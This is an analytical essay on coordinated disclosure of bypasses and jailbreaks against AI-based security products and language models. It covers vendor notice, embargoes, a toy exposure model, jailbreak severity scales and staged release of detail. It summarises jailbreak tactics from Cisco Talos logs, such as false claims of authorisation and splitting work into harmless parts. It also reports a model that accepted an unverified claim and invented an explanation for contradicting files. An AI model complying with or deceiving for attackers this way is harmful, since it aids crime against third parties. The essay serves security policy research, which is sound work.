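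The decision should depend on whether the vendor can do anything useful before publication, as Cylance and Proofpoint both could. Developers can do least about open-weight models, because anyone can download them and the developer can't update the copies. Even so, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, treat the lack of a central patch as a reason for more caution. An attack that works on those copies will presumably keep working, so its details stay dangerous after any embargo.

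Attackers may already know about a bypass, as some open-source maintainers now assume they do about bugs found with AI. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) reported that different groups were sending in the same Linux kernel bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Stanley added that the large number of private reports was causing accidental leaks, though some of his colleagues still thought the search for such bugs was too slow and expensive for others to repeat easily.

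All of this evidence concerns bugs in code, and there seems to be no comparable count for bypasses of trained models. The closest evidence is research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, in which one of them combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. If outsiders can do that, criminals probably can too. But this only supports a short embargo, because the vendor needs to know about a bypass more urgently if attackers already know about it. Under the Linux kernel's documented process, finders report even bugs that count as public to the maintainers.

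Skylight also made a fair point about marketing. With the older detection methods it recommended, Cylance's customers would lose two of the promised advantages of a pure AI product, light demands on the computer and infrequent updates, and buyers have a legitimate interest in knowing that. In their CSET brief, Lohn and Hoffman also call for disclosures to reach users "rather than just vendors", though "just" implies that vendors should be told too.

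Most customers lose little if the finder notifies the vendor and publishes two weeks later. They can drop the product almost as easily then, and the vendor may have learned which settings reduce the risk. The exception is a customer about to sign a long contract. A vendor that keeps advertising the same claims after a private report has much less ground to complain when the finder publishes.

Finally, some finders expect the vendor to ignore a private report or suppress it with a non-disclosure agreement. The *Arbitrary Cipher* team reported its jailbreak to OpenAI and Google on 20 May 2026. OpenAI replied within days, but Google answered neither of two reports sent through Gemini's reporting tool. To reach Anthropic, the team emailed individual researchers whose addresses it had found on the company's papers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that when reporting channels fail, some researchers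 will publish anyway, to get attention, to retaliate or to force a quick fix.

That explains why people lose patience with vendors, but it doesn't justify publishing without contacting them first. The same team got a prompt answer from one company and none from another, so a finder can't know in advance whether a vendor will reply. A finder who has written, waited and heard nothing can fairly publish and mention that the vendor didn't respond. Sending a report usually doesn't require joining a bounty program or signing anything.

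### The DirectDefense dispute

On 9 August 2017, DirectDefense, a security firm in Denver, claimed that a competitor's product, Carbon Black's Cb Response, was leaking customers' secrets. Cb Response records activity on a company's computers so that staff can investigate attacks. The claim concerned privacy rather than fooling a model, but the case is a well-documented example of what can go wrong when a firm publishes claims about a security product without first showing them to the vendor.

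Cb Response could send unfamiliar programs to VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. Paying subscribers can download files that others have submitted. DirectDefense's *Harvesting Cb Response Data Leaks for fun and profit* reports that the company's staff noticed in mid-2016 that some of these files were internal software from large companies. They downloaded about 100 and found passwords, keys to cloud accounts and financial models. They traced the files to a streaming company, a social media company and a financial firm, among others, and told the affected customers.

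DirectDefense did not notify Carbon Black before publishing. Its post described the arrangement as "the world's largest pay-for-play data exfiltration botnet" and invited readers to imagine 2,000 customers with 7 million computers uploading every new file. It also called the leak "nearly impossible" to stop, although one of its recommendations was to turn the uploads off.

Carbon Black replied that the feature was off by default and came with a warning. This narrowed the story considerably, because the leak affected only customers who had turned the feature on. Adrian Sanabria of Savage Security, quoted by Krebs on Security, pointed out that dozens of other vendors also sent files to VirusTotal, some without their customers' knowledge.

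In *Feature or Flaw, the Risk Still Exists*, DirectDefense acknowledged that it had already seen the default setting and the manual, so it did not need Carbon Black to point them out. It also maintained that Carbon Black's own installers advised customers to turn the feature on. The original post mentioned neither the default setting nor this advice. Private notice would still have helped, because once Carbon Black had raised the default setting in writing, DirectDefense could hardly have published without mentioning it, and it would have had to present its evidence about the installers at the same time.

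DirectDefense defended its decision much as Skylight would two years later, calling the problem "not a vulnerability in the product" but an architectural issue between vendors. However, its original post has a section headed "Discovering the Vulnerability". Lemos (2017), in *Carbon Black EDR Service Exposing Customer Data Through Cloud Scanning*, quoted the firm's president, Jim Broome, as believing the issue was "much broader than just one vendor". He was right, which made it harder to explain why the firm built its post around one vendor. There was also no rush, since about a year had passed between the discovery and the post.

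The press made the errors worse. Krebs on Security complained that few reporters had asked which scanning service was involved or whether DirectDefense had contacted Carbon Black. DataBreaches.net, in *Top next gen security firm leaking terabytes of customer data* (2017), admitted repeating other outlets' reports without checking them. Krebs on Security advised reporters to treat any scoop that doesn't mention contact with the vendor as a "giant red flag" and a likely sign of hype. That goes a little far, because Skylight gave no notice and its main finding was correct. A reporter who sees no sign of contact should call the vendor before deciding whether to trust the scoop.

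Publication did some good. The leaked passwords were real, and nine days later Krebs on Security (2017) reported that Carbon Black had found a different bug while reviewing the claims. On some Macs, Cb Response misidentified ordinary documents as programs and uploaded them. This bug did not contribute to the 2016 discovery, since it was only about three months old and DirectDefense had written that it had seen no evidence of leaking documents. A private report might have prompted the same review, though perhaps not as quickly.

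### Arguments for telling the vendor first

The main argument for notice is that publication exposes customers until the vendor responds. In September 2026, one researcher published flaws in three vendors' security products within weeks. CrowdStrike was still investigating when the flaw in its product, known as FalconFlank, was published. Techzine reported that the company advised customers to switch off a setting that removes suspicious macros from Office files. Another setting still gave customers some protection, but they had to make the change themselves and quickly.

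Supporters of full disclosure answer that customers were already exposed to anyone who had found the flaw independently. That is true, but publication also exposes them to people who couldn't have found it themselves. There may be many such people if the post includes working details, and few if it doesn't. Publication also helps customers who can protect themselves without the vendor, for instance by adding another layer of detection. When only the vendor knows which setting helps, telling the vendor first is clearly better for customers.

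Notice also lets the vendor correct overclaims before they spread, as the DirectDefense case suggests, but only if the finder sends evidence. In 2025, a researcher sent Elastic, which sells endpoint security, several reports of a way to run code remotely and get past its detection rules. Elastic couldn't reproduce the problem, and by its account the researcher declined to share a working example and then posted the claim publicly. According to SecurityWeek, the post was later updated with alleged evidence of a crash, which Elastic also rejected. Although the researcher had notified Elastic, outsiders had no good way to tell who was right.

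Vendors have their own reasons to play down a finding. BlackBerry Cylance disputed the word "universal" while customers were waiting for the fix. A researcher should take seriously the facts a vendor offers, such as a default setting or a failed attempt to reproduce the bypass, but can ignore how the vendor characterizes the bypass.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, shows how notice can work without giving the vendor a veto. It gave developers 14 days' notice of its 2026 jailbreak benchmark, which compared eight open-weight models. Maple and colleagues explain that publishing comparisons differs from reporting a single defect. Developers could have blocked publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. MLCommons also withheld each model's results for individual types of harm, because it couldn't yet give reliable margins of error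 and one of its members had argued that results this sensitive had to be accurate. By checking its automated judges against human ratings, MLCommons itself had found that they tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, though the developers might have caught some of those errors in the two weeks.

The publisher may also have a commercial interest. Sanabria noted that DirectDefense was a partner of Cylance, which stood to gain if Carbon Black lost customers. He didn't believe that DirectDefense was acting for Cylance, but thought that singling out one vendor among many made it look that way. Loeb raised the same suspicion about Skylight without evidence. A biased publisher can still be right, and notifying the vendor puts the claims in front of the people with the strongest motive to find mistakes in them. Notice doesn't remove the conflict of interest, though, so a finder who sells a rival product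 should also disclose the connection. Readers won't learn of it from a statement that the vendor had 30 days' notice.

The last argument for notifying the vendor is that it takes little effort. That is usually true of the first message, but the correspondence can take months. It lasted five months for *Whisper Leak*, and SEC Consult gave up on its correspondence with CrowdStrike after four.

Notifying the vendor can also carry legal risk. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out that AI providers' terms may prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection, and that a broad reading of those terms can deter people from looking for flaws. A finder who reports to such a provider may be admitting to a breach of contract. Publishing under one's own name reveals the same breach, so notifying adds risk mainly for finders who would otherwise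 publish anonymously or keep quiet. The other drawbacks of notifying are manageable if the finder sends one complete report with a publication date and agrees to extensions only when there is a reason.

### Whether software norms carry over to AI

Many of these arguments borrow from the disclosure norms for software vulnerabilities. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against adopting those norms too readily. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 as what it called an experiment in "responsible disclosure". OpenAI's critics also used the language of computer security. Researchers at the University of Washington published Grover, a fake news generator, arguing that malicious people would build their own anyway and that defenders needed one to study.

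Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a given publication helps attackers more than defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the knowledge or heard it from each other anyway, and on whether they can use it, which is easier if the publication contains everything they need. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

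A hypothetical calculation shows how the zone arises. Suppose an attacker's gain from publication is the chance that he could use the method, multiplied by the chance that he wouldn't have found it himself. An expert might have a 95% chance of being able to use it and a 10% chance of not finding it, so he gains 0.095. A novice with a 5% chance of being able to use it and no chance of finding it gains 0.05. Someone in between, with a 70% chance of being able to use it and a 90% chance of not finding it, gains 0.63. Publishing a ready-made tool raises the novice's gain sharply, because he no longer needs much skill.

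Under the framework, how much publishing helps defenders similarly depends on what they already knew and what they can use. It also depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Greater potential harm magnifies the effect of publishing, whether that effect is good or bad.

The answers to these questions tend to favor disclosing ordinary software flaws. Programmers can often write a complete patch within weeks, updates can spread it automatically, and attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw anyway. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits instead. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Detection tools help only partly, because attackers can learn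 to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than in computer security. They did not consider the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion does not settle whether to publish.

Their examples are mostly of AI as the attacker's tool. When the AI belongs to the defender, the same factors give a mixed answer:

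| Factor | Ordinary software flaw | Misuse of AI | Bypass of an AI-based security product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Depends on their skill and computing power | Unclear, though some jailbreaks are easy to find |
| Is there an effective remedy? | Usually a complete patch | Often only a change in social habits | Usually a partial mitigation |
| Can the remedy spread quickly? | Yes, through updates | Rarely | Yes, if the vendor runs the model |

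Privately notifying a vendor is well worthwhile if it can quickly send every customer a partial remedy. But because the remedy is partial, the details may still help attackers after the embargo. The framework therefore supports notifying the vendor but weakens the case for eventually publishing everything, as is customary with software vulnerabilities. This counts against the argument that the difference between AI and software justifies publishing without warning.

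Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do. If everyone who found a jailbreak assumed that others had it and posted it immediately, developers would never get a warning, even about jailbreaks that only one person had found.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think AI should adopt software's disclosure system, with a time-limited embargo followed by publication. Their main factual claim is that developers "can usually implement a fix" once they know about a jailbreak, but they don't give a success rate. Their evidence that simple public techniques still produce many universal jailbreaks also suggests that fixing one reported jailbreak leaves many others. But that research found universal jailbreaks in only two of the four models tested, so some developers may be doing much better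 than others.

The two positions differ less than they appear to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential even after a fix, so they adopt the software timetable but not its full technical disclosure. They also consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has patched it, and nothing in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework contradicts this. The two positions still differ on whether a finder should publish on a fixed date if the developer hasn't found a good remedy.

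For hosted models, Barton-Cooper and Gleave have the better case, because the developer can change a safety classifier for all its users at once and has little reason to hurry without a deadline. For open-weight models, Shevlane and Dafoe's caution seems right, because a developer can't recall copies it doesn't control, even with a deadline. The software side of their comparison has also weakened since 2020, because patching has fallen so far behind disclosure that a finder can't assume a fix will arrive before the details are published.

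### When no-notice publication is defensible

Publishing without notice is easiest to defend when the work describes a general weakness and doesn't claim that any particular product is exploitable. Academic researchers have long done this, and few people object. Disagreement begins when researchers test commercial products to make a general point, as *ADVERSA* did. The case for not notifying the vendor then depends on the claim that the vendor would learn nothing new.

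Publishing without notifying the vendor first is also defensible when criminals are already using the bypass and customers can protect themselves now. The finder should still tell the vendor at the moment of publication and leave out anything the criminals may not have. People disagree about what counts as evidence that criminals know about a bypass. Reports of actual attacks clearly count. Linux kernel developers also accept as evidence that a bug was found with an AI tool. This is reasonable given how many duplicate reports they receive, but nobody has shown that different people find the same bypass nearly as often.

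Some vendors can't be reached because they have closed or publish no contact details. Most people would accept publication after a documented search for a contact, though they may disagree over how hard the finder has to look. Emailing individual staff, as the *Arbitrary Cipher* team did, is more than many would expect. A well-founded fear of legal action is a more controversial reason for not notifying the vendor. It is a good reason not to write to the vendor directly, but a coordinator such as CERT/CC may be able to pass the report on.

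The most contested case is a weakness that the vendor can't mitigate but users can, perhaps by dropping the product. Delaying publication would then leave users at risk without any benefit. But the finder usually has to guess what the vendor can do, and may guess wrong, as Ashkenazy did when he expected Cylance's repair to be slow. A wrong guess is less likely for a downloaded open-weight model or a product that its maker no longer supports. Misleading marketing adds little to the argument for publishing without notice unless the vendor has already had a chance to correct it.

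None of these conditions justifies a careless claim or the release of working details. Skylight deserves credit for withholding the details in July 2019, but it had tested and named one product whose vendor was easy to reach, and it did not point to any attacks already under way.

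## Estimating how much abuse publication would enable

Much of the disagreement over notifying vendors is about how many extra attacks publication would cause before the vendor can respond. Skylight and its critics argued about this without counting any attacks. A finder can't count attacks in advance, but can work out how large the increase would have to be for publishing first to do more harm, and check whether past cases suggest an increase of that size.

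### An illustrative exposure model

Suppose that attackers use a bypass at a steady rate of a₀ attacks a day while it is secret and a₁ a day once it is public. The vendor needs Tₙ days to fix it after a private notice, and Tₚ days if the finder publishes first and the vendor has to hurry. Customers then suffer a₀ × Tₙ attacks before the fix in the first case and a₁ × Tₚ in the second. Publishing first does less harm only if

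a₁ / a₀ < Tₙ / Tₚ

This is a toy model, and nobody has fitted it to data. Its use is in showing which guesses matter.

Cylance updated its servers three days after Skylight's post. If a private report would have taken 90 days to produce the same fix, publishing first was less harmful unless it multiplied the rate of abuse by more than 30 (90 / 3). By Skylight's account, the home edition was still vulnerable to the technique after 51 days. That lowers the threshold to about 1.8 (90 / 51), so even a doubling of abuse would have made publication the more harmful choice.

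Assuming 90 days favors publication. A vendor that can repair its product in three days under pressure could probably do it within 14 days of a private report with a firm publication date, and the limit would then be 4.7. Comparing immediate publication with an endless wait makes publication look better than comparing it with a private report that has a deadline.

The model also assumes that attacks stop when the fix arrives, which is often untrue when the fix is to a trained model. For example, Kumari reports in *Explained* that Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. About one in twenty of the attacks that used to work still would. If the finder publishes the details after such a fix, some abuse continues under either plan, and never publishing them would avoid part of it.

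Real attack rates vary over time, and one careful intrusion may do more damage than a thousand clumsy attempts. Publication lets some customers protect themselves, which lowers a₁. The model also leaves out longer-term effects, such as whether a vendor that has been embarrassed once responds faster to the next report.

The hardest number to guess is a₀, because the finder usually can't see how many attackers already know or use the bypass. If none know it, a₀ is zero and publishing first can't be the less harmful choice on this count, however fast the repair. If many already use it, the ratio may be close to 1 and publication changes little. The same product, with the same repair time, can therefore fall on either side of the limit.

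### What happened after software flaws became public

Research on ordinary software gives estimates for both sides of the inequality. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security news and mailing-list site, to measure how disclosure affected when vendors released patches. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were faster than closed-source vendors.

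If that rate is constant over time, multiplying it by 2.5 cuts the average wait for a fix to 40% of its original length, so an average of 90 days in private would become 36 in public. Tₙ / Tₚ is then 2.5, and publishing first does less harm only if it multiplies abuse by less than 2.5. The study's data come from the early 2000s, before automatic updates were common and before Project Zero's deadlines, so the figure may not be accurate for today's vendors.

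Abuse can rise by far more than 2.5 times. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that exploited a flaw before its disclosure date. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known to have been. These attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

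Publishing first would have done slightly better at the very bottom of that range and worse everywhere else, usually by a huge margin. However, Bilge and Dumitraş studied only flaws that attackers were already using, which are a small minority. They also counted every attack equally. Before disclosure, the attackers typically picked a few targets and tried to stay unnoticed. Afterward, other criminals put the same flaws into mass-produced malware, so the damage surely rose by less than the number of attacks.

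Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded attacks on decoy computers in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* Attacks spiked and then declined after a vendor patched a secret flaw, but fell after it patched one that was already public. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, so even a well-coordinated disclosure leads to some attacks on people who haven't updated. The effect is weaker for a hosted model, because its developer doesn't have to publish what changed.

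Studies of rediscovery help estimate a₀, since an attacker can't use a secret flaw without finding or buying it. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and estimated that 15% to 20% have at least two independent finders within a year. For Android, the share reached 20% within 90 days. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) reported a much lower figure. It used data on more than 200 privately held exploits and found that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws per year.

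The gap comes partly from what each team could observe. Bug trackers record what many people find while searching the same popular programs, often with similar tools. The owners of a private stockpile have presumably kept the flaws they thought others would miss. For a finder who used an obvious method, the higher figure is probably the better guide.

The choice greatly affects the model's result. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one attacker has the bypass while it is secret, and that publication would give it to five equally active attackers. The expected number of attackers rises from 0.2 to 5, a ratio of 25, just under Cylance's limit of 30 for a three-day fix. At RAND's rate, the chance over 90 days is about 1.4%, and the ratio is over 300. Both studies predate the AI tools that made duplicate reports routine, so the current rate for software is probably higher. There is still no such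 count for bypasses.

In 2026, attackers quickly began using published exploits for Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. In early April, a researcher using the name Chaotic Eclipse published BlueHammer, which used an unpatched flaw in Defender to let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. The security firm Huntress reported attacks using it from 10 April, about a week after publication. Microsoft released a fix on 14 April. Within days the researcher had published two more Defender exploits: RedSun, which also gave full control, and UnDefend, which interfered with Defender's updates. Huntress reported attacks using both while they still had no patch.

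The researcher released finished tools that exploited software vulnerabilities, not bypasses of the model that classifies files. The case is therefore a poor match for Skylight's July post, though a closer one for what Skylight released in September. It also isn't enough to determine a₁, because Huntress sees only its own customers and the exploits are useful only to an attacker who already has access to the computer. But anyone who plans to publish working code against a security product should expect criminals to try it within days.

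Language models have also let more people use such code. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a report by Cisco's threat research group Talos, describes a French-speaking operator who used AI to expand public exploit code for React2Shell, a flaw in the React web framework, into a system for stealing passwords and keys. His target list had 9,180 hosts, and the stolen files appear to come from 54 of them, about 0.6%. Talos judged him to be a novice-to-intermediate programmer and saw no sign that he could have found the flaw himself. He fits Shevlane and Dafoe's description of the attackers who gain most from publication, except that the model supplied much of the skill.

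### What attackers do with bypasses and jailbreaks

There is much less evidence about bypasses. For the Cylance technique, the only evidence is the 2020 reports linking similar methods to TrickBot and Emotet. To estimate the effect of publication, someone would need to count files that used the technique before and after July 2019, much as Bilge and Dumitraş did for exploits. The vendor was best placed to do this. No such count seems to exist, so it is a guess to say either that Skylight endangered customers or that it did no harm.

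Jailbreaks are slightly better documented because attackers sometimes leave records of their conversations with a model. Many AI coding tools log the user's prompts on the computer where they run. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of logs it collected from people who used these tools for crime, fraud or vulnerability research.

It found that most of the time, the person claimed to have permission and the model complied without checking. Some people said they owned the equipment. Others described the work as an authorised security exercise, or divided it into parts that looked harmless separately. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. The pattern appeared in models from more than one developer.

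One man was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model first objected that many of the recipients had never signed up for his service and called the plan close to phishing. He replied that they were his former users. The model accepted this unverified claim, although the project's files contradicted it, and made up an explanation for the contradiction.

Refusals did sometimes hinder attackers. One model would not test a company's systems for some apparent novices without proof of authorisation. Another resisted helping a man build a tool to knock websites offline, but only after it had written the basic version. He seemed to control nearly 2,000 hacked Android televisions. A third attacker got tired of arguing with a model that refused him and switched to one without safeguards, which did the work. He then copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

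For people like these, publishing a jailbreak would have changed little, because they already got what they wanted by asking. The evidence therefore supports a ratio near 1 for ordinary cybercrime in mid-2026. If developers start checking claims of permission, the ratio would rise, because asking would no longer work and a published technique would become more useful.

The logs also have gaps that probably bias the result. Cisco Talos could analyze only records that careless attackers had left exposed, and more careful attackers may use better methods. It doesn't report the total number of people or their success rate. In the cases that looked like vulnerability research, it often couldn't tell whether people who claimed to have permission actually had it. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that novices struggled to get further than building their tools, so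 a model's compliance doesn't always lead to an attack. The logs also provide no evidence about chemical or biological weapons, which developers guard against more heavily and which don't interest ordinary criminals.

Another way to estimate a₀ is to measure what it would cost an attacker to find a jailbreak independently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, measured this for four models. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every field tested, and $24 was enough for one that extracted information about cyberattacks alone. Some components were already on public forums and in code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

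The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. An organised criminal group could still afford that, but most casual users could not. Few people are likely to have a universal jailbreak for either of these stronger models, and publishing one would remove most of that cost for everybody else, whereas publishing one for Grok 4.5 would save each reader $58.

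These estimates become outdated quickly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, reports that in January 2026 an Anthropic defence withstood 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours of testing without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. In February, Britain's AISI developed a new attack method against closed models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A failed search is useful evidence that one team's methods didn't work within its budget, but it doesn't guarantee that another team will fail.

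Even if every model has jailbreaks, it is still necessary to estimate how much abuse publishing one would enable. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the US standards institute, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof establishes that bypasses exist, but an attacker can't use it to learn where to look or how much effort the search will take. Publishing a bypass matters because it gives attackers both pieces of information.

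### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after a government shutdown over a jailbreak that the company considered minor. The scale rates how much a jailbreak helps someone carry out cyberattacks, using four scores that Anthropic calls axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No further | Expert-level results, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences |
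| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

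The scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for example if no remedy is likely soon or if the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous new flaw in common software, but they can't lower it.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. Capability gain measures whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a beginner, while ease of weaponization measures how much skill with language models a user needs to get that output. A jailbreak could require a very patient and inventive user and still give a professional hacker something no other tool provides.

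Adding the scores makes sense if each is roughly logarithmic, so that one more point means several times as much of the thing measured. Adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities, and expected harm is plausibly the product of how much the jailbreak offers attackers, how many tasks it covers and how many people can use it. But a logarithmic score of zero stands for a factor of one, so it doesn't reduce the product to zero. Without a special rule, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new would still get a high total if it were public, easy to use and broad.

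On the CJS scale, a finding with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, and scoring stops there regardless of the other axes. Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) mentions one such finding, a harmless demonstration of a database attack taken from common tutorials. At the other end, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4.

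Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging program. The flaw became public in December 2021. In two hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a model at that time into discovering the flaw when no other tool could, which would have been a large gain for an attacker. In a third, a jailbroken present-day model does the same thing, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the rating falls to CJS-0.

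This baseline can shift within months. In autumn 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on developing exploits for Google Chrome. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos. Users can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards, although running it takes a lot of computing power. A jailbreak that unlocked the same kind of exploit development in a hosted model would probably have scored high on capability gain before GLM-5.3 appeared, but would score much lower now.

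Discounting help that attackers can already get elsewhere is the right way to estimate how much extra abuse publication would cause, since attackers gain little from another source of the same help. But it is a poor way to judge whether a developer has protected its model properly. One badly guarded model lowers the ratings of jailbreaks for every other developer's models, and a jailbreak can be rated CJS-0 even if the safeguard failed completely.

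### Who assigns the score

Resilient Cyber objects that companies would maintain the scale used to judge their own models, which creates the same credibility problem as software vendors running their own scoring systems. It favors an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. The author discloses that he is a founding member of AIVSS, OWASP's competing scale, but his objection doesn't depend on that interest, because a low CJS rating makes it easier for a developer to keep a model on sale.

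The rule against lowering a score gives less protection than it seems to, because it applies only after someone has scored the axes. A vendor that wants a low rating can give capability gain a zero at the start by arguing that existing tools are just as good, and it can usually find a tool that comes close.

Outsiders can sometimes check that argument. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the behaviour that had alarmed the government. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* is wary of one company setting terms for the industry but agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, though Techzine acknowledges knowing few of the specifics. Other researchers could run the same comparison if they had the prompts. A finder who disagrees with a rating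 can publish a score for each axis with reasons, which is more informative than arguing over the total.

A newer scale gives more companies control but does not solve the problem. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, and it too measures capability gain against a moving baseline. The framework has four scores from 0 to 3. The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs much like one with no safeguards. The top score for scope requires useful work in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

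In the Forum's framework, capability gain limits how low or high the rest of the rating can go, so a jailbreak that offers little can't rank as critical just because it is famous. The Forum says a finding that scores zero can still be harmful, but should be handled under ordinary policies and security ratings. It is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

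Both scales omit most of the circumstances in which people use a model. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot and a jailbroken agent with access to a company's servers can get the same score. Kumari reports that Microsoft thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. Neither scale covers malware classifiers or email filters, so a finding like Skylight's would get no rating.

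Neither one contains evidence of actual attacks. Software security had the same problem with CVSS severity scores. Resilient Cyber cites research suggesting that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone works no better than choosing at random. A separate system, EPSS, now estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days, using data from sensors that record real attempts. A similar system for jailbreaks would come close to estimating a₁, but it would need the developers' own misuse records, which a finder doesn't have.

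### What publication does to the score

Discoverability is the only axis the finder directly controls. A jailbreak that took months to find and that nobody else knows scores zero on it. Once the finder posts the technique, the jailbreak gets the full score, and its total may rise by a level or more even though the model is as vulnerable as before. Publication is therefore part of the harm under CJS, as it is in the exposure model.

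A jailbreak can have a high severity score even if publishing it would enable little extra abuse. One that anyone could find in fifteen minutes gets the full discoverability score while it is still private. This raises its severity, but publishing it adds little because a₁ is already close to a₀. The finder should therefore look at how much publication would change the discoverability score, not at the total score. Publication does the most damage when the technique is hard to find but powerful, broad and easy to use once known. Before publication, such a jailbreak may have a lower total score than a familiar one with the same effects.

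This could distort how vendors respond. If a company handles reports in order of CJS level, it will get to a public jailbreak before a secret one, so a finder can move a report up the queue by publishing the technique. Anthropic's assessors may raise a score that understates the danger, but the draft doesn't require them to do so for this reason. A vendor could remove this incentive to publish by also scoring every private report as if the technique were already public, and using that second score to schedule repairs.

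## Choosing the delay and the level of detail

A finder who has told the vendor still has to decide when to publish and how much to reveal. People often treat these as one decision, because under the software norm the finder can release everything once users have the patch. If no patch will remove the weakness, it makes more sense to decide them separately. Skylight ended up doing this in 2019, when it published its finding in July and the working details in September. A finder can plan such stages from the start, with a date for each level of detail.

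### A ladder of release

Each level of detail adds to the one before. Defenders here are the people who run the product or build other protections around it.

| What the finder publishes | What defenders gain | What buyers gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a bypass exists | A reason to check settings and add another layer | A question for the vendor before they sign | Confidence that a search can succeed |
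| Its class of weakness and success rate | A way to judge urgency and choose other controls | A figure to compare with the marketing | A smaller area to search |
| The method in outline | Enough to write detection rules and search old logs | Little more | Often enough to rebuild it, if they are skilled |
| Working material | A direct test of their own system and of any fix | Proof, if they can run the test | A finished attack that novices can use |

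A finder who discloses the least detail still has to be believed. In October 2026, researchers from the security firm Calif did this by taking full control of an iPhone 18 Pro in front of a conference audience in Paris. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026) reports that Apple soon fixed most of the flaws, and that Calif had not published the technical details.

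Just knowing that a bypass exists can help attackers. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for the best-protected models would probably cost more than $14,000. Suppose a criminal group could make $50,000 from one but sees only a 20% chance of finding it. The expected return is $10,000, so the search isn't worth the cost. If a credible announcement raises the group's estimate to 60%, the expected return rises to $30,000 and the search becomes worthwhile. The effect is much smaller when everyone already assumes bypasses exist. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-5.6 system card that Britain's AISI had found universal jailbreaks for getting help with cyberattacks, often within hours.

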